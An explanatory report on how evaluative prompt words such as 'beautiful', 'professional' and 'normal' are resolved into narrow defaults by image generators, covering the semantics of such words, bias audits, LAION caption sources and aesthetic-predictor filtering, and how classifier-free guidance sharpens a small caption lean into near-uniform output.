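# Evaluative words in generative models: how "beautiful", "professional" and "normal" become narrow defaults

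## What an evaluative word leaves open

An image generator is an AI system that turns a written prompt into a picture. A user who types "a beautiful house" has not specified a country, century, building material or budget, so the system supplies them. When prompts use words such as "beautiful", "professional" and "normal", the system often supplies much the same details from one picture to the next. Researchers establish this through audits, in which they send a model a fixed set of prompts and count the results. Most audits deal with pictures, but a user who asks a chatbot for a "professional" email leaves just as much unspecified.

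"Beautiful", "professional" and "normal" are evaluative words. A speaker uses an evaluative word to rate something, but the word does not state the standard behind the rating, which is a norm that some person or group applies. If the user has not stated the standard either, the word is open. Silk, in *Evaluational Adjectives*, groups adjectives of personal taste, aesthetic adjectives and moral adjectives in one broad class.

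A request for a beautiful house first leaves open which other houses to compare it with. "Beautiful" is a gradable adjective, like "tall" or "large". Things can be more or less beautiful, and the word applies once they pass some threshold. That threshold usually depends on a comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing this one with. McNally and Stojanovic, in *Aesthetic Adjectives*, illustrate the point with a line adapted from a travel site, "This place is beautiful for a three-star hotel." The same place might not count as beautiful among palaces. A house can likewise be beautiful for a terraced street in Leeds, for a farm, or compared with everything in an architecture magazine, and a painter given these as three commissions would paint three different houses.

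Fixing the comparison class would still leave open whose taste counts. Height has one dimension, so people who know Ayumi's and Mihajlo's heights may argue over whether Ayumi is tall, but they cannot sensibly argue over which of the two is taller. Beauty has many dimensions. On McNally and Stojanovic's account, the beauty of a place may depend on the terrain, the vegetation and the colour of the sky, and people weigh these differently. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about two houses and still disagree about which is more beautiful.

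The grammar of an evaluative word can hide whose judgment it expresses. "Tasty" implies that someone has tasted the thing. A person who has never eaten shortbread can say that it is apparently tasty, but not simply that it is tasty. Linguists call such words predicates of personal taste. McNally and Stojanovic argue that "beautiful" works differently, since "the vase is beautiful to me" sounds odd in ordinary use. Their tests rely largely on their own intuitions about English, and they call one of the main tests tentative. If they are right, a sentence with "beautiful" has no natural place to mention who is judging, so the rating sounds like a plain fact about the vase.

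What counts as beautiful also depends on purpose. A beautiful house for an estate agent's brochure has an open front door and no people, but one for a ghost story may need to be half in ruins.

A user who types "a beautiful house" leaves a lot unspecified but apparently has no sense of having left anything out. In *Aesthetic Adjectives Lack Uniform Behavior*, Liao, McNally and Meskin showed objects to 45 people in the United States and asked how much sense it made, on a scale from 1 to 7, to ask a bare question about each one. "Is this long?" scored 4.00, presumably because people wanted to know what to compare the object with. "Is this beautiful?" scored 5.38, about as high as "Is this spotted?" at 5.16. Answers from 45 people about four adjectives would not settle much alone, but written usage points the same way. In a 450-million-word collection of American English, the researchers found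 no case of "beautiful" with a phrase like "for a hotel" attached. Their explanation is that people take the comparison class for "beautiful" from the kind of thing in front of them, without needing further context. For an image generator asked for a beautiful house, that kind of thing is whatever its training pictures showed under the name "house".

### Thin words, thick words and "normal"

Evaluative words differ in how much they describe. Philosophers call "good" and "bad" thin because calling an act bad tells the listener almost nothing else about it. They call "selfish" thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that an act can be bad in any number of ways, but it counts as selfish only if the person gives herself some priority over others. Thick words also tend to depend on a culture. "Chaste" has a use only where people hold a certain kind of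 sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it. Philosophers disagree about how to draw the line between thin and thick, but a difference of degree is enough to sort the words in this report.

"Beautiful" is near the thin end, so calling a house beautiful implies nothing about its roof. "Elegant" is thicker. Someone may find a huge gilded palace beautiful but would have trouble calling it elegant. Liao and colleagues draw the same contrast by calling "beautiful" verdictive and "elegant" substantive.

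"Professional" is also a thick term, but a more complicated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of words, including "artist", that seem to have a descriptive sense and an evaluative sense, either of which can apply without the other. Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in the descriptive sense but may still fall short of what an artist should be. "Professional" plausibly works the same way, since a paid photographer can be unprofessional. "A professional portrait" could therefore mean a portrait by a paid photographer, a portrait of someone dressed for work, or a portrait that meets some employer's idea of respectability. The descriptive sense matters for audits because the word's meaning explains why an auditor would find fewer swimming costumes under "professional", while a shortage of headscarves reflects somebody's idea of an office.

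"Normal" can mean both "usual" and "approved", so someone who asks for "a normal family" may want a common sort of family or a proper one.

### Why a picture has to commit

A person who hears "I want a beautiful house" can ask what sort of house the speaker likes, or leave the details vague. Readers of novels often do the latter, and may follow a family for three hundred pages without picturing the roof of their house.

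A picture has to settle details that a word like "beautiful" leaves open. The philosophical paper *Explaining Depiction* argues that a picture cannot show something as "simply a table". It has to show a more definite kind of table, perhaps three-legged and square-topped, from some point of view. No picture fixes the table's shape down to the last detail, but a picture of a beautiful house still needs a pitched or flat roof, walls of some material, and a street, a field or a lake in front.

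*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) lists details that a prompt can omit but a picture must have, including light, texture, visual style, camera angle and location. The breakfast and the pet in "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" depend on the country, as do the banknotes and the position of the steering wheel in "a man counting money in a car". Even "tall" needs a reference point, which the paper notes may differ between Japan and South Africa. Hutchinson and colleagues expected a model given an incomplete prompt to rely on correlations in its training data, which they saw as a risk for stereotyping.

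They also pointed out some ways round the problem. A stick figure has no skin colour, a person seen from behind needs no particular face, and a varied set of pictures can cover several readings of one prompt. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because one detailed picture of a house still has to show walls of a particular material, such as brick or stone.

### Three kinds of default

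A default is what a model produces for a feature that the prompt doesn't specify. Discussions of bias in image generators often fail to distinguish between three situations that require different evidence.

The simplest default is the one for an unmarked noun, such as "a person". Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent four near-synonyms ("a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone") to two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected 3,200 photorealistic pictures. Automatic face-analysis software classified 96.4 percent of the people in them as white. These labels are only the software's guesses, but no plausible error rate would make the group racially mixed. Google's model produced 93.7 percent women and OpenAI's produced 70.6 percent men, although "someone" gave 72.5 percent women in OpenAI's model.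 Two companies' models can therefore share a default for one feature and have opposite defaults for another, and switching to a synonym can reverse the result.

An evaluative word can trigger its own default, as when a user asks for "a beautiful person". *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that the prompt "an attractive person" led to faces close to a "White ideal". This result alone doesn't show that the word "attractive" had an effect, because the model may already return white faces for "a person". To isolate the word's effect, an auditor has to run the same model with and without the word and compare the results.

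Finally, a model can apply an evaluative norm when the prompt contains no evaluative word. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 generators prompts built from ethnic and national categories, sex terms and occupations, with no mention of looks. They then asked 550 adults in the United States to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. This goes further than producing white faces for "a person", which favors one category among several, because these generators favored the high end of a scale of merit that was not in the prompt. Alvero and colleagues treat the scores as measures of particular standards, in this case the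 raters', and not as the truth about beauty.

### When a norm is hidden

A norm is hidden when it is stated in neither the prompt nor the output. Suppose a user types "a beautiful house" and gets a picture of a white villa with a pool. The prompt names no standard, and nothing in the output explains that the villa is beautiful by the standards of property advertising. A line of text such as "a modern villa; other styles are possible" would have made the norm explicit without changing the picture. Whether a norm is hidden doesn't depend on whether it is bad or whether anyone meant to conceal it.

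People who share a norm have the most trouble noticing it. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) reports a study in which participants in 27 countries scored, from 1 to 5, how well pictures from two generators reflected their own surroundings. The prompts named no country. The average score was below 3 in every country except the United States (3.35) and India (3.23), and Greece had the lowest, at 1.94. Both generators are several years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern shows how the same picture can look like an ordinary street to one viewer and foreign to another.

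A hidden norm is also hard to refuse, because users can hardly object to a standard that has never been mentioned. *Position* (2025), which criticises training image generators towards one general taste, calls the user's ability to dissent from an imposed aesthetic norm "resistibility" and argues that such training removes it by design.

### Matching usage and narrowing

A default can be reasonable. If a picture has to include a wall, the most common kind is a sensible choice. Whether that choice is still reasonable across many pictures depends on how the outputs compare with the way people use the evaluative word.

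Suppose the people of a town call a hundred local houses beautiful, sixty of them old and forty modern. A generator that returns roughly sixty old houses and forty modern ones in a hundred attempts matches their usage. Another generator returns an old house every time. Each of its pictures is defensible, and is even the safest single guess, but the modern houses never appear. This is narrowing, which means that the outputs vary less than the things people apply the word to. Because narrowing is a property of the whole run, nobody can detect it in one picture.

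Measuring variety is the easier half of the job. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, generated 250 pictures per model for prompts such as a photo of a house in a given country, and had a second AI model answer questions about each picture, for instance about the material of the walls. They turned the answers into a score taken from the study of biodiversity:

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

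Here n is the number of possible answers and H is the Shannon entropy of the answers, which is zero when every picture gives the same answer and largest when all answers are equally common. The term e^H is the effective number of answers, and the score runs from 0 to 1. In one result, Stable Diffusion 3.5, a generator with openly available weights, made 88 percent of its British houses brick and 99 percent of its Egyptian houses stone. If there were four possible materials and the remaining houses were split evenly among the other three, the British houses would have an effective 1.65 materials and a score of about 0.22, and the Egyptian houses would have 1.07 materials and a score of about 0.02.

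A low score does not amount to narrowing, however, because most British houses may really be brick. The score compares the pictures with one another, not with real houses. This lets Basu and colleagues cover countries that have no good photograph collection, but checking the pictures against usage takes other evidence. That evidence is easy to find for some words, such as "person". English speakers apply the word to everybody, and most of the world's people are not white, so 96.4 percent cannot match usage. Evidence for "beautiful" is much harder to find, since nobody has counted the houses that people call beautiful. An auditor has to ask people, and the answer may depend on who is asked.

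Narrow output can also look very good. FLUX.1, another generator that Basu and colleagues tested, scored high on visible wealth and upkeep but low on variety. The researchers suggest a trade-off between polish and diversity. A user who sees one picture at a time would not notice the lack of variety.

### The path of a prompt

Several stages between the training data and the finished picture supply the missing details. Developers train a generator on a vast number of captioned images. The captions are often text from the web pages where the images appeared, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn that such text may be only loosely related to what the image shows.

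When a user types "a beautiful house", many products first have a language model expand or reword the request, a step called prompt rewriting. The image generator may therefore receive a paragraph about a stone cottage with roses round the door. A text encoder then turns the words into numbers that steer the picture. Most published audits have studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. At each step, a technique called guidance pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes this prompt from an empty one.

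A reward model is a separate model that scores a generator's outputs. Developers use the scores to train, steer, filter or rank generators. Most reward models learn from preference data, records of which of several pictures people chose or ranked higher.

The same difficulty arises in scoring, because researchers now also ask general-purpose AI models to judge pictures from written instructions that themselves contain open words. The guide for an AI evaluator in *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators, reserves a score of four out of five for pictures with a "professional feel" and five for those that are "Beautiful, polished, and visually excellent". The instructions for a similar judge in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) include the question "Would a viewer find this visually appealing?" without specifying which viewer.

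## How captions and aesthetic filters give the word its first meaning

An image generator learns the word "beautiful" from the captions of its training images. Suppose the owner of a holiday villa posts a photograph of it online with the description "beautiful villa with sea view". The page's code stores this description as alt text, which browsers display if the image fails to load and screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, saves a copy of the page. Anyone who wants training data can then extract each image's address and alt text from the archive.

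LAION, a German non-profit, did this for LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.86 billion pairs. As *LAION-5B* (2022) explains, the builders first dropped tiny images and captions of fewer than five characters. They then checked whether each caption fitted its picture, using CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns pictures and texts alike into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP places a picture and a fitting text close together, and the builders measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

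similarity = (i · t) / (|i| |t|)

Here i is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. English pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.28, and pairs in other languages needed at least 0.26. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, gives the collection's size before the check as 50 billion pairs, so about 12 percent passed.

CLIP itself learned from captioned pictures. In each batch, training adjusts the model so that every caption lies near its own picture and far from the others. "Beautiful" therefore ends up near whatever the pictures captioned with it share and the other pictures lack. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used a CLIP model as their text encoder, so they started with such associations before training on more captioned pictures. If many owners caption pictures of villas "beautiful" and hardly anybody does so for bungalows, the word will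 steer generated pictures towards villas, regardless of how much people like bungalows.

### Captions from people with something to sell

Alt text is meant for blind readers, but most people who write it seem to have other readers in mind. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's visual investigation of LAION-5B, reports that under 40 percent of images on the web have any alt text. The sites that do supply it are heavily represented in the dataset. About one in forty of its image-caption pairs comes from Pinterest, where users learned to write a description before posting a picture. Another 140 million come from Shopify, which hosts online shops whose owners write alt text to rank well in search engines. One caption gives only the name of a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses and the brand that sells them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of word frequencies in large training sets,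 likewise found "for sale" and "T - Shirt" among the common phrases in LAION's English captions.

Sellers have good reason to call a house beautiful, while people who live in one rarely have a reason to caption it. A model's first standard for "beautiful" is therefore probably skewed towards things for sale, photographed to attract buyers.

A count of evaluative words by type of website would show how strong this tendency is, but published counts are scarce and come from other settings. *Aesthetic Attributes Assessment of Images* (2019) counted words in a small collection of photo critiques and found "beautiful" 386 times and "interesting" 708 times in comments about a photograph's subject. Those commenters were judging photographs, so their word choices are a poor guide to what a shopkeeper writes.

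There is better evidence that models follow their captions, but it concerns gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of people in an earlier LAION collection. For each of more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often pictures whose captions contained the word showed women rather than men. They then generated at least a hundred pictures per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit from the caption data explained about 64 percent of the variation between words in the gender of the people generated. For CLIP models, the figure was between 57 and 71 percent, depending on the test images.

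The fit for CLIP was weaker on a second word list with more general terms, including adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that this is because such words often describe things other than people. "Beautiful" is often used this way. The study also shows only a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on altered captions to see whether its pictures changed. Among captions that were not neutral, 21 percent of those for pictures of women were negative in tone, against 33 percent for men, so a model trained on such pairs will be given praise more often with pictures of women.

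### English captions only

LAION-5B contains about 2.3 billion image-text pairs with English captions, almost as many in all other languages together, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. Buschek and Thorp calculate that there are 1.6 English captions for every English speaker, but only one Swahili caption for every 35 Swahili speakers. But the language labels are unreliable. The software labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with some 300,000 speakers, and most of the captions in a sample of these were in English or another language.

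The makers of Stable Diffusion's first version trained it on a subset of images with English captions. A Swahili caption can hardly teach a model what the English word "beautiful" means, but excluding the caption also excludes the picture. Someone in Mombasa who posts a photograph of a "nyumba nzuri", a fine house, is making the same kind of judgement as a villa owner who captions a photograph "beautiful house", but an English-only selection discards the Mombasa photograph along with its caption.

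*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) separated the language of captions from the content of pictures by translating every caption in a web sample of 128 million pairs into English, then filtering the sample again and training a CLIP model on the result. The wider range of pictures improved the model, even on English-language tasks. *No Filter* (2024) found that training on English pairs alone hurts models most on pictures from poorer communities. Developers might do so anyway because English-only training can score better on popular benchmarks. The paper suggests training on data in all languages first, then briefly on English data.

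### When a machine writes the caption

Many developers now replace web captions with ones written by an image-captioning model. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) did this for about a billion images. The new captions averaged 49 words or word fragments, compared with 10 for the originals. They also used a wider vocabulary and often included plain descriptive words such as "white" and "background".

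Captions written by a describing model could weaken the shopkeepers' influence on "beautiful" in one of two ways. If the model writes "a white villa with a pool, beside the sea", the generator learns nothing about "beautiful" from that image and caption. If the model writes "a beautiful villa", the generator learns the describing model's usage, which came from that model's own training data. The generator may therefore still associate "beautiful" with villas rather than bungalows.

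Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026), in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, used a model to caption every training image for its image generator, ERNIE-Image. For a later stage of training, a larger model rewrote the captions in the styles users write in, from strings of keywords to full instructions. ERNIE-Image therefore learned the word "beautiful" largely from other models' imitations of users.

### One number for visual appeal

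Many developers also choose which pictures to keep by using an aesthetic predictor, a model that gives an image one score for visual appeal. The best documented is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It scores the picture and ignores the caption, so it doesn't teach a generator the word "beautiful" directly. But if a developer discards low-scoring pictures, the generator also learns words like "house" and "street" from high-scoring ones, so it draws on attractive photographs even for a plain request for a house.

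Christoph Schuhmann, the schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor himself. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a model that predicts how people answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It is remarkably small. CLIP first turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the predictor computes a weighted sum:

score = w · e + b

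Here e is the embedding, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. The published network has several layers, but they are all linear, so together they reduce to one such sum. People weigh the features of a house differently, but the predictor uses the same weights for everyone.

Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. He chose the linear one because it gave "in our subjective view the visually most appealing results" when he used it to rank LAION's images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar choice, which Schuhmann describes in an unlisted video about the work. He included each of three sets of ratings once in the training data because, by his own taste, that worked best. This was reasonable for a volunteer's side project, and Schuhmann invited others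 to improve on it. His taste had much more influence once large companies started using the result.

### The people behind the ratings

Taylor and colleagues traced the three sets through code repositories, documentation and old chat messages. The sets differ a good deal in size and in how many people judged each picture.

| Set | Images | Median ratings per image | Source of the images | Who rated them |
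|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 201 | dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | Members of the site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1 | Early image generators | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | LAION-5B | 18 volunteers |

Photographs from the contest site make up about 60 percent of the training images. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews between them. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 percent were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged hobby photographers from small American cities.

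In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. According to the set's documentation, its raters were mostly Western and their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". In both SAC and LAION-Logos, the typical picture has only one rater, so the predictor learned that person's reaction as the picture's score.

The ratings also measure different things. A SAC volunteer rated a picture on its own, while a contest member rated it as an entry on a set theme, such as skyscapes. The 2012 AVA paper found that entries on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the raw scores may therefore have learned to give gloomy subjects lower scores, however good the photograph. The paper argues that without context for the scores, it is hard to tell what a model trained on them has learned, so the dataset keeps the full spread of votes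 for each picture. The paper also found that photographs that divided opinion tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann's predictor uses only the average, so a photograph that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 2 counts as 5.5, the same as one that everybody finds passable.

LAION later acknowledged that these sets, about 400,000 rated images in all, were limited. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky announced a plan to gather new ratings from a community of AI users. One of the two had already retrained the predictor with a newer version of CLIP but the same three sets.

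### What the filter keeps

Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions and published subsets at several cut-offs. About 600 million images, a quarter of the total, scored 5 or more, and the makers of Stable Diffusion used these to train its first version. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney also used this subset to fine-tune its generator. Only 12 million images scored 6 or more, and 625,000, about one in 3,800, reached 6.5. Researchers often use this smallest subset to fine-tune models and test new training methods. They also use the predictor to rate generated images, as they do with reward models trained on preference data.

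As the cut-off rises, the images come from a different mix of websites. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, built a searchable database of the images that scored 6 or more. Pinterest supplied over a million of them, followed by Fine Art America, which sells prints, and the stock photo agency 123RF. Taylor and colleagues compared images scoring at least 4.5 with those scoring at least 6.5. The 25 most common web domains supplied about 36 percent of the images in the lower-cut-off subset and 52 percent in the higher one. In the first subset, these domains were mostly shops, stock photo sites and web hosts. The domains new to the top 25 in the second were mainly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

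To see who appears in the top subset, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score)) ]

If a word appears in 2 percent of all captions and 4 percent of captions for high-scoring images, the fraction is 2 and the PMI is positive. If the word and the score are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is zero.

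Of all the identity terms that Taylor and colleagues tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in the most captions in the top subset (15,706). Images whose captions mentioned men, Jews or Muslims were more likely to be filtered out, while those whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to stay. Images whose captions mentioned LGBTQ+ people were also more likely to be filtered out, and such captions were very rare. Among 625,000 captions, "gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

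These figures describe captions, which are an imperfect guide to who is in a picture. "White" had a PMI of −0.95, meaning it appeared at most about half as often as chance would predict. But a search for "white" also finds white horses and white villas, and, as Taylor and colleagues point out, captions seldom mention the race of white people. The result for women could also come from the type of picture. If captions mention women more often in portraits and men more often in pictures of sport or clothing, a predictor that scores portraits highly would produce the same gap without responding to gender.

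### Paintings, pots and the museum test

Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work scored that high. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", in which art is judged by white, Western tastes, and they attribute the Japanese exception to the West's long fascination with Japanese art.

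Their own table of departments supports a simpler explanation for much of this, which is that the predictor tends to give low scores to photographs of objects. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, nor did any medieval European work. In the department of European sculpture and decorative arts, only one of 37,709 images did. That department's median score was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the department of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. These departments consist largely of objects, such as statues, pots and jewellery, which the museum has photographed for its catalogue. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's higher scores for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern.

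The zeros prove little, because even if the 6,191 images from Africa, the Americas and Oceania had reached 6.5 at the same rate as European sculpture, the expected number would be only 0.16. At the lower threshold of 6, Islamic art did better than European sculpture, with 15 of 13,054 images against 12 of 37,709, though the Islamic department also holds manuscript paintings. Comparing departments is too crude to test fairly for the effect of culture. A better test would compare similar objects, such as Persian miniatures with European book illustrations, or African masks with European ones.

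The filter's effect is the same whether or not this objection is right about the cause. Where a culture's most admired works are carved, woven or cast, a filter that gives low scores to photographs of objects removes them. Less extreme cut-offs than 6.5 also remove many images. The median score was below 5 in 15 of the museum's 19 departments, so the cut-off of 5 for Stable Diffusion's first version would have excluded at least half of the images from each of those departments. The 15 include Islamic art and Egyptian art, but also Greek and Roman art and the American Wing.

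Nearly every work in Taylor and colleagues' test on paintings is flat, so the test avoids the problem of objects. They used the predictor to score 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Of the 10,733 realist works, 634 reached 6.5, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, had 208 of his 214 pictures score above 6.5, compared with one of 762 for Pablo Picasso. Cortès and a second street painter, Antoine Blanchard, account for roughly one in six of the WikiArt images that reached 6.5. The predictor clearly gives higher scores to recognisable scenes, and neither the medium nor a divide between Western and other art can explain the difference within this collection.

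### From the scores to their cause

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Some of their own results fit this description badly. Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than realist ones, and a Hokusai wave does not look like a photograph. The ERNIE Team report high scores for anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated pictures, although they give only a handful of anime and snapshot examples. "Conventional pictures of scenes and people" is probably a safer description than photorealism.

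In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested the predictor on photographs of 210 real faces by making the skin lighter or darker in small steps and leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The originals scored near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Changing the brightness of the background by the same amount lowered it about as much, so visible tampering in general seems to lower the score. On 54 computer-generated faces, however, the same procedure showed a strong preference for darker skin. An auditor who had used only generated faces would have reported a bias that practically disappears in real photographs.

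Xu's result is evidence against a simple preference for light or dark skin, but it doesn't affect the findings on gender and culture. Changing the brightness of someone's skin doesn't change their sex, hair or clothes, and Xu did not alter captions or test works of art. Xu also treats the result as support for the photorealism reading, which goes too far because a predictor could give a low score to a badly edited photograph and still give high scores to a watercolour.

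The raters' tastes may explain the predictor's bias, but this is still an inference. Western hobby photographers supplied most of the ratings, and the predictor gives high scores to the sort of picture that such photographers enter in contests. But the predictor scores each picture from its CLIP embedding, and some of the bias could come from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not published. A test would keep CLIP and the images fixed, collect ratings from different people, and retrain the predictor.

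Baidu's work gives a rough idea of how much might change with different raters. The ERNIE Team collected judgements from people with backgrounds in art, design and photography, many of them from Chinese art schools, and compared several predictors with their rankings of 1,000 images. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. LAION's predictor reached 0.29 and Baidu's own reached 0.74, as expected given that the team trained it on judgements collected in the same way. The two predictors also differ in size and design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the raters alone.

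### Filters in current models

The evidence about LAION's predictor bears most directly on generators from 2022. Developers have since disclosed less about their training data. In 2024, Stability AI described the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". An auditor can still measure such a model's pictures but usually cannot trace a default to a particular filter.

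The ERNIE Team sorted ERNIE-Image's training images into 10,000 categories and scored them all with Baidu's aesthetic predictor. Within a category, higher-scoring pictures appear more often in training. Categories with higher average scores also get more weight, so a subject can appear less often because people tend to photograph it badly. The sorting is meant to keep common subjects from crowding out rare ones, and it may well do so, but the scoring gives less weight to rare subjects that look plain.

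The annotators behind the scores saw two pictures at a time and were asked to choose the more aesthetically pleasing one. They first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement, because the team had found that people's sensitivity varied widely and that training could not reliably improve it. Even after this screening, annotators who worked through the same set of pictures together ranked them inconsistently, which the team attributed to their different implicit standards. The team therefore had each annotator rank a set alone and then combined the results.

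## How sampling and preference training narrow a word to one look

Captions and filters make an image generator draw some kinds of house more often than others. If captions call villas beautiful somewhat more often than bungalows, a generator that simply reproduced its training data would still draw bungalows fairly often. Two later steps strengthen this bias until the generator nearly always produces one look. Guidance does this each time the generator makes a picture, while preference training changes the generator itself.

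### How guidance multiplies a small lean

At each sampling step, a diffusion model's neural network predicts which part of the current picture is noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed making this prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerating the difference. One network can do both jobs if developers drop the caption from some training examples at random. The sampler combines the two predictions like this:

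guided noise = ε(x, ∅) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1 it overshoots. (Ho and Salimans number the weight differently, so their w is one less than the w used here.)

By Bayes' theorem, the difference between the two predictions marks the direction in which a picture becomes more likely to carry the caption c. Multiplying the difference by w counts that likelihood w times over, so guidance aims at the distribution

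p_w(x) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is how common a picture is in the training data and p(c | x) is the probability that such a picture has the caption c.

Suppose the training pictures show two styles of house, A and B, in equal numbers. The word "beautiful" appears in the captions of 30 percent of the A houses and 20 percent of the B houses. At w = 1, style A makes up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60 percent of the pictures generated for "a beautiful house", the same as its share of the training pictures with "beautiful" in the caption. At other weights, the odds of A against B are (0.3 / 0.2)^w, or 1.5^w.

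| Guidance weight w | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 65% | 1.91 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 1.43 |
| 7.5 | 20.9 | 95% | 1.20 |

The last column is e^H, the measure of variety from biodiversity research, which would be 2 for an even split. The captions are the same in every row. At w = 7.5, only about one picture in 22 shows style B, although B makes up two in five of the houses captioned "beautiful". This is narrowing in the strict sense, and it happens after training has finished.

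The figures in the table depend only on the ratio between the two styles. They would be the same if captions called 3 percent of A houses and 2 percent of B houses beautiful, so a word that rarely appears in captions can narrow as sharply as a common one.

Developers accept the loss of variety because guided pictures look better. The usual test is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a large set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. Lower is better, and too little variety raises the score. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the FID of DiT-XL/2, a research model that generates pictures from category labels, fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a guidance weight of 1.5. A little guidance therefore improves the score even though the test penalizes low variety.

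Higher weights are harder to defend on those grounds. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that weights above 1 often reduce diversity and oversaturate the colours. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-known pattern in which FID is best at low weights, while the Inception Score, which is closer to a measure of single pictures, keeps improving as the weight rises. A developer who judges pictures one at a time therefore has a reason to choose a higher weight than one who compares whole sets. The tests in *Position* used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at a weight of 4, which would give style A about 84 percent in the example.

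### What real samplers do

The percentages in the table describe the distribution that guidance aims at. Real samplers only approximate it because they apply the rule to noisy pictures rather than finished ones, as *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains. Early in sampling, a picture is little more than noise and could still turn into either style. At w = 5, the factor that would lead to the intended distribution is the average of 0.3^5 and 0.2^5, or about 0.0014. The guidance rule takes the average first and then raises it to the power, so it in effect uses 0.25^5, or about 0.0010. Such differences build up over the steps. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple case in which Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided sampling misses its target.

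Pfrommer and colleagues worked out what guidance produces instead, under simplified assumptions. In their model, the pictures for one prompt form several clusters, while the pictures for the empty prompt form a single broad cloud. Guidance pushes each cluster further from the centre of the cloud, which exaggerates whatever is typical of the cluster. It also concentrates the results around the single picture that the sampler would reach if it started from no noise.

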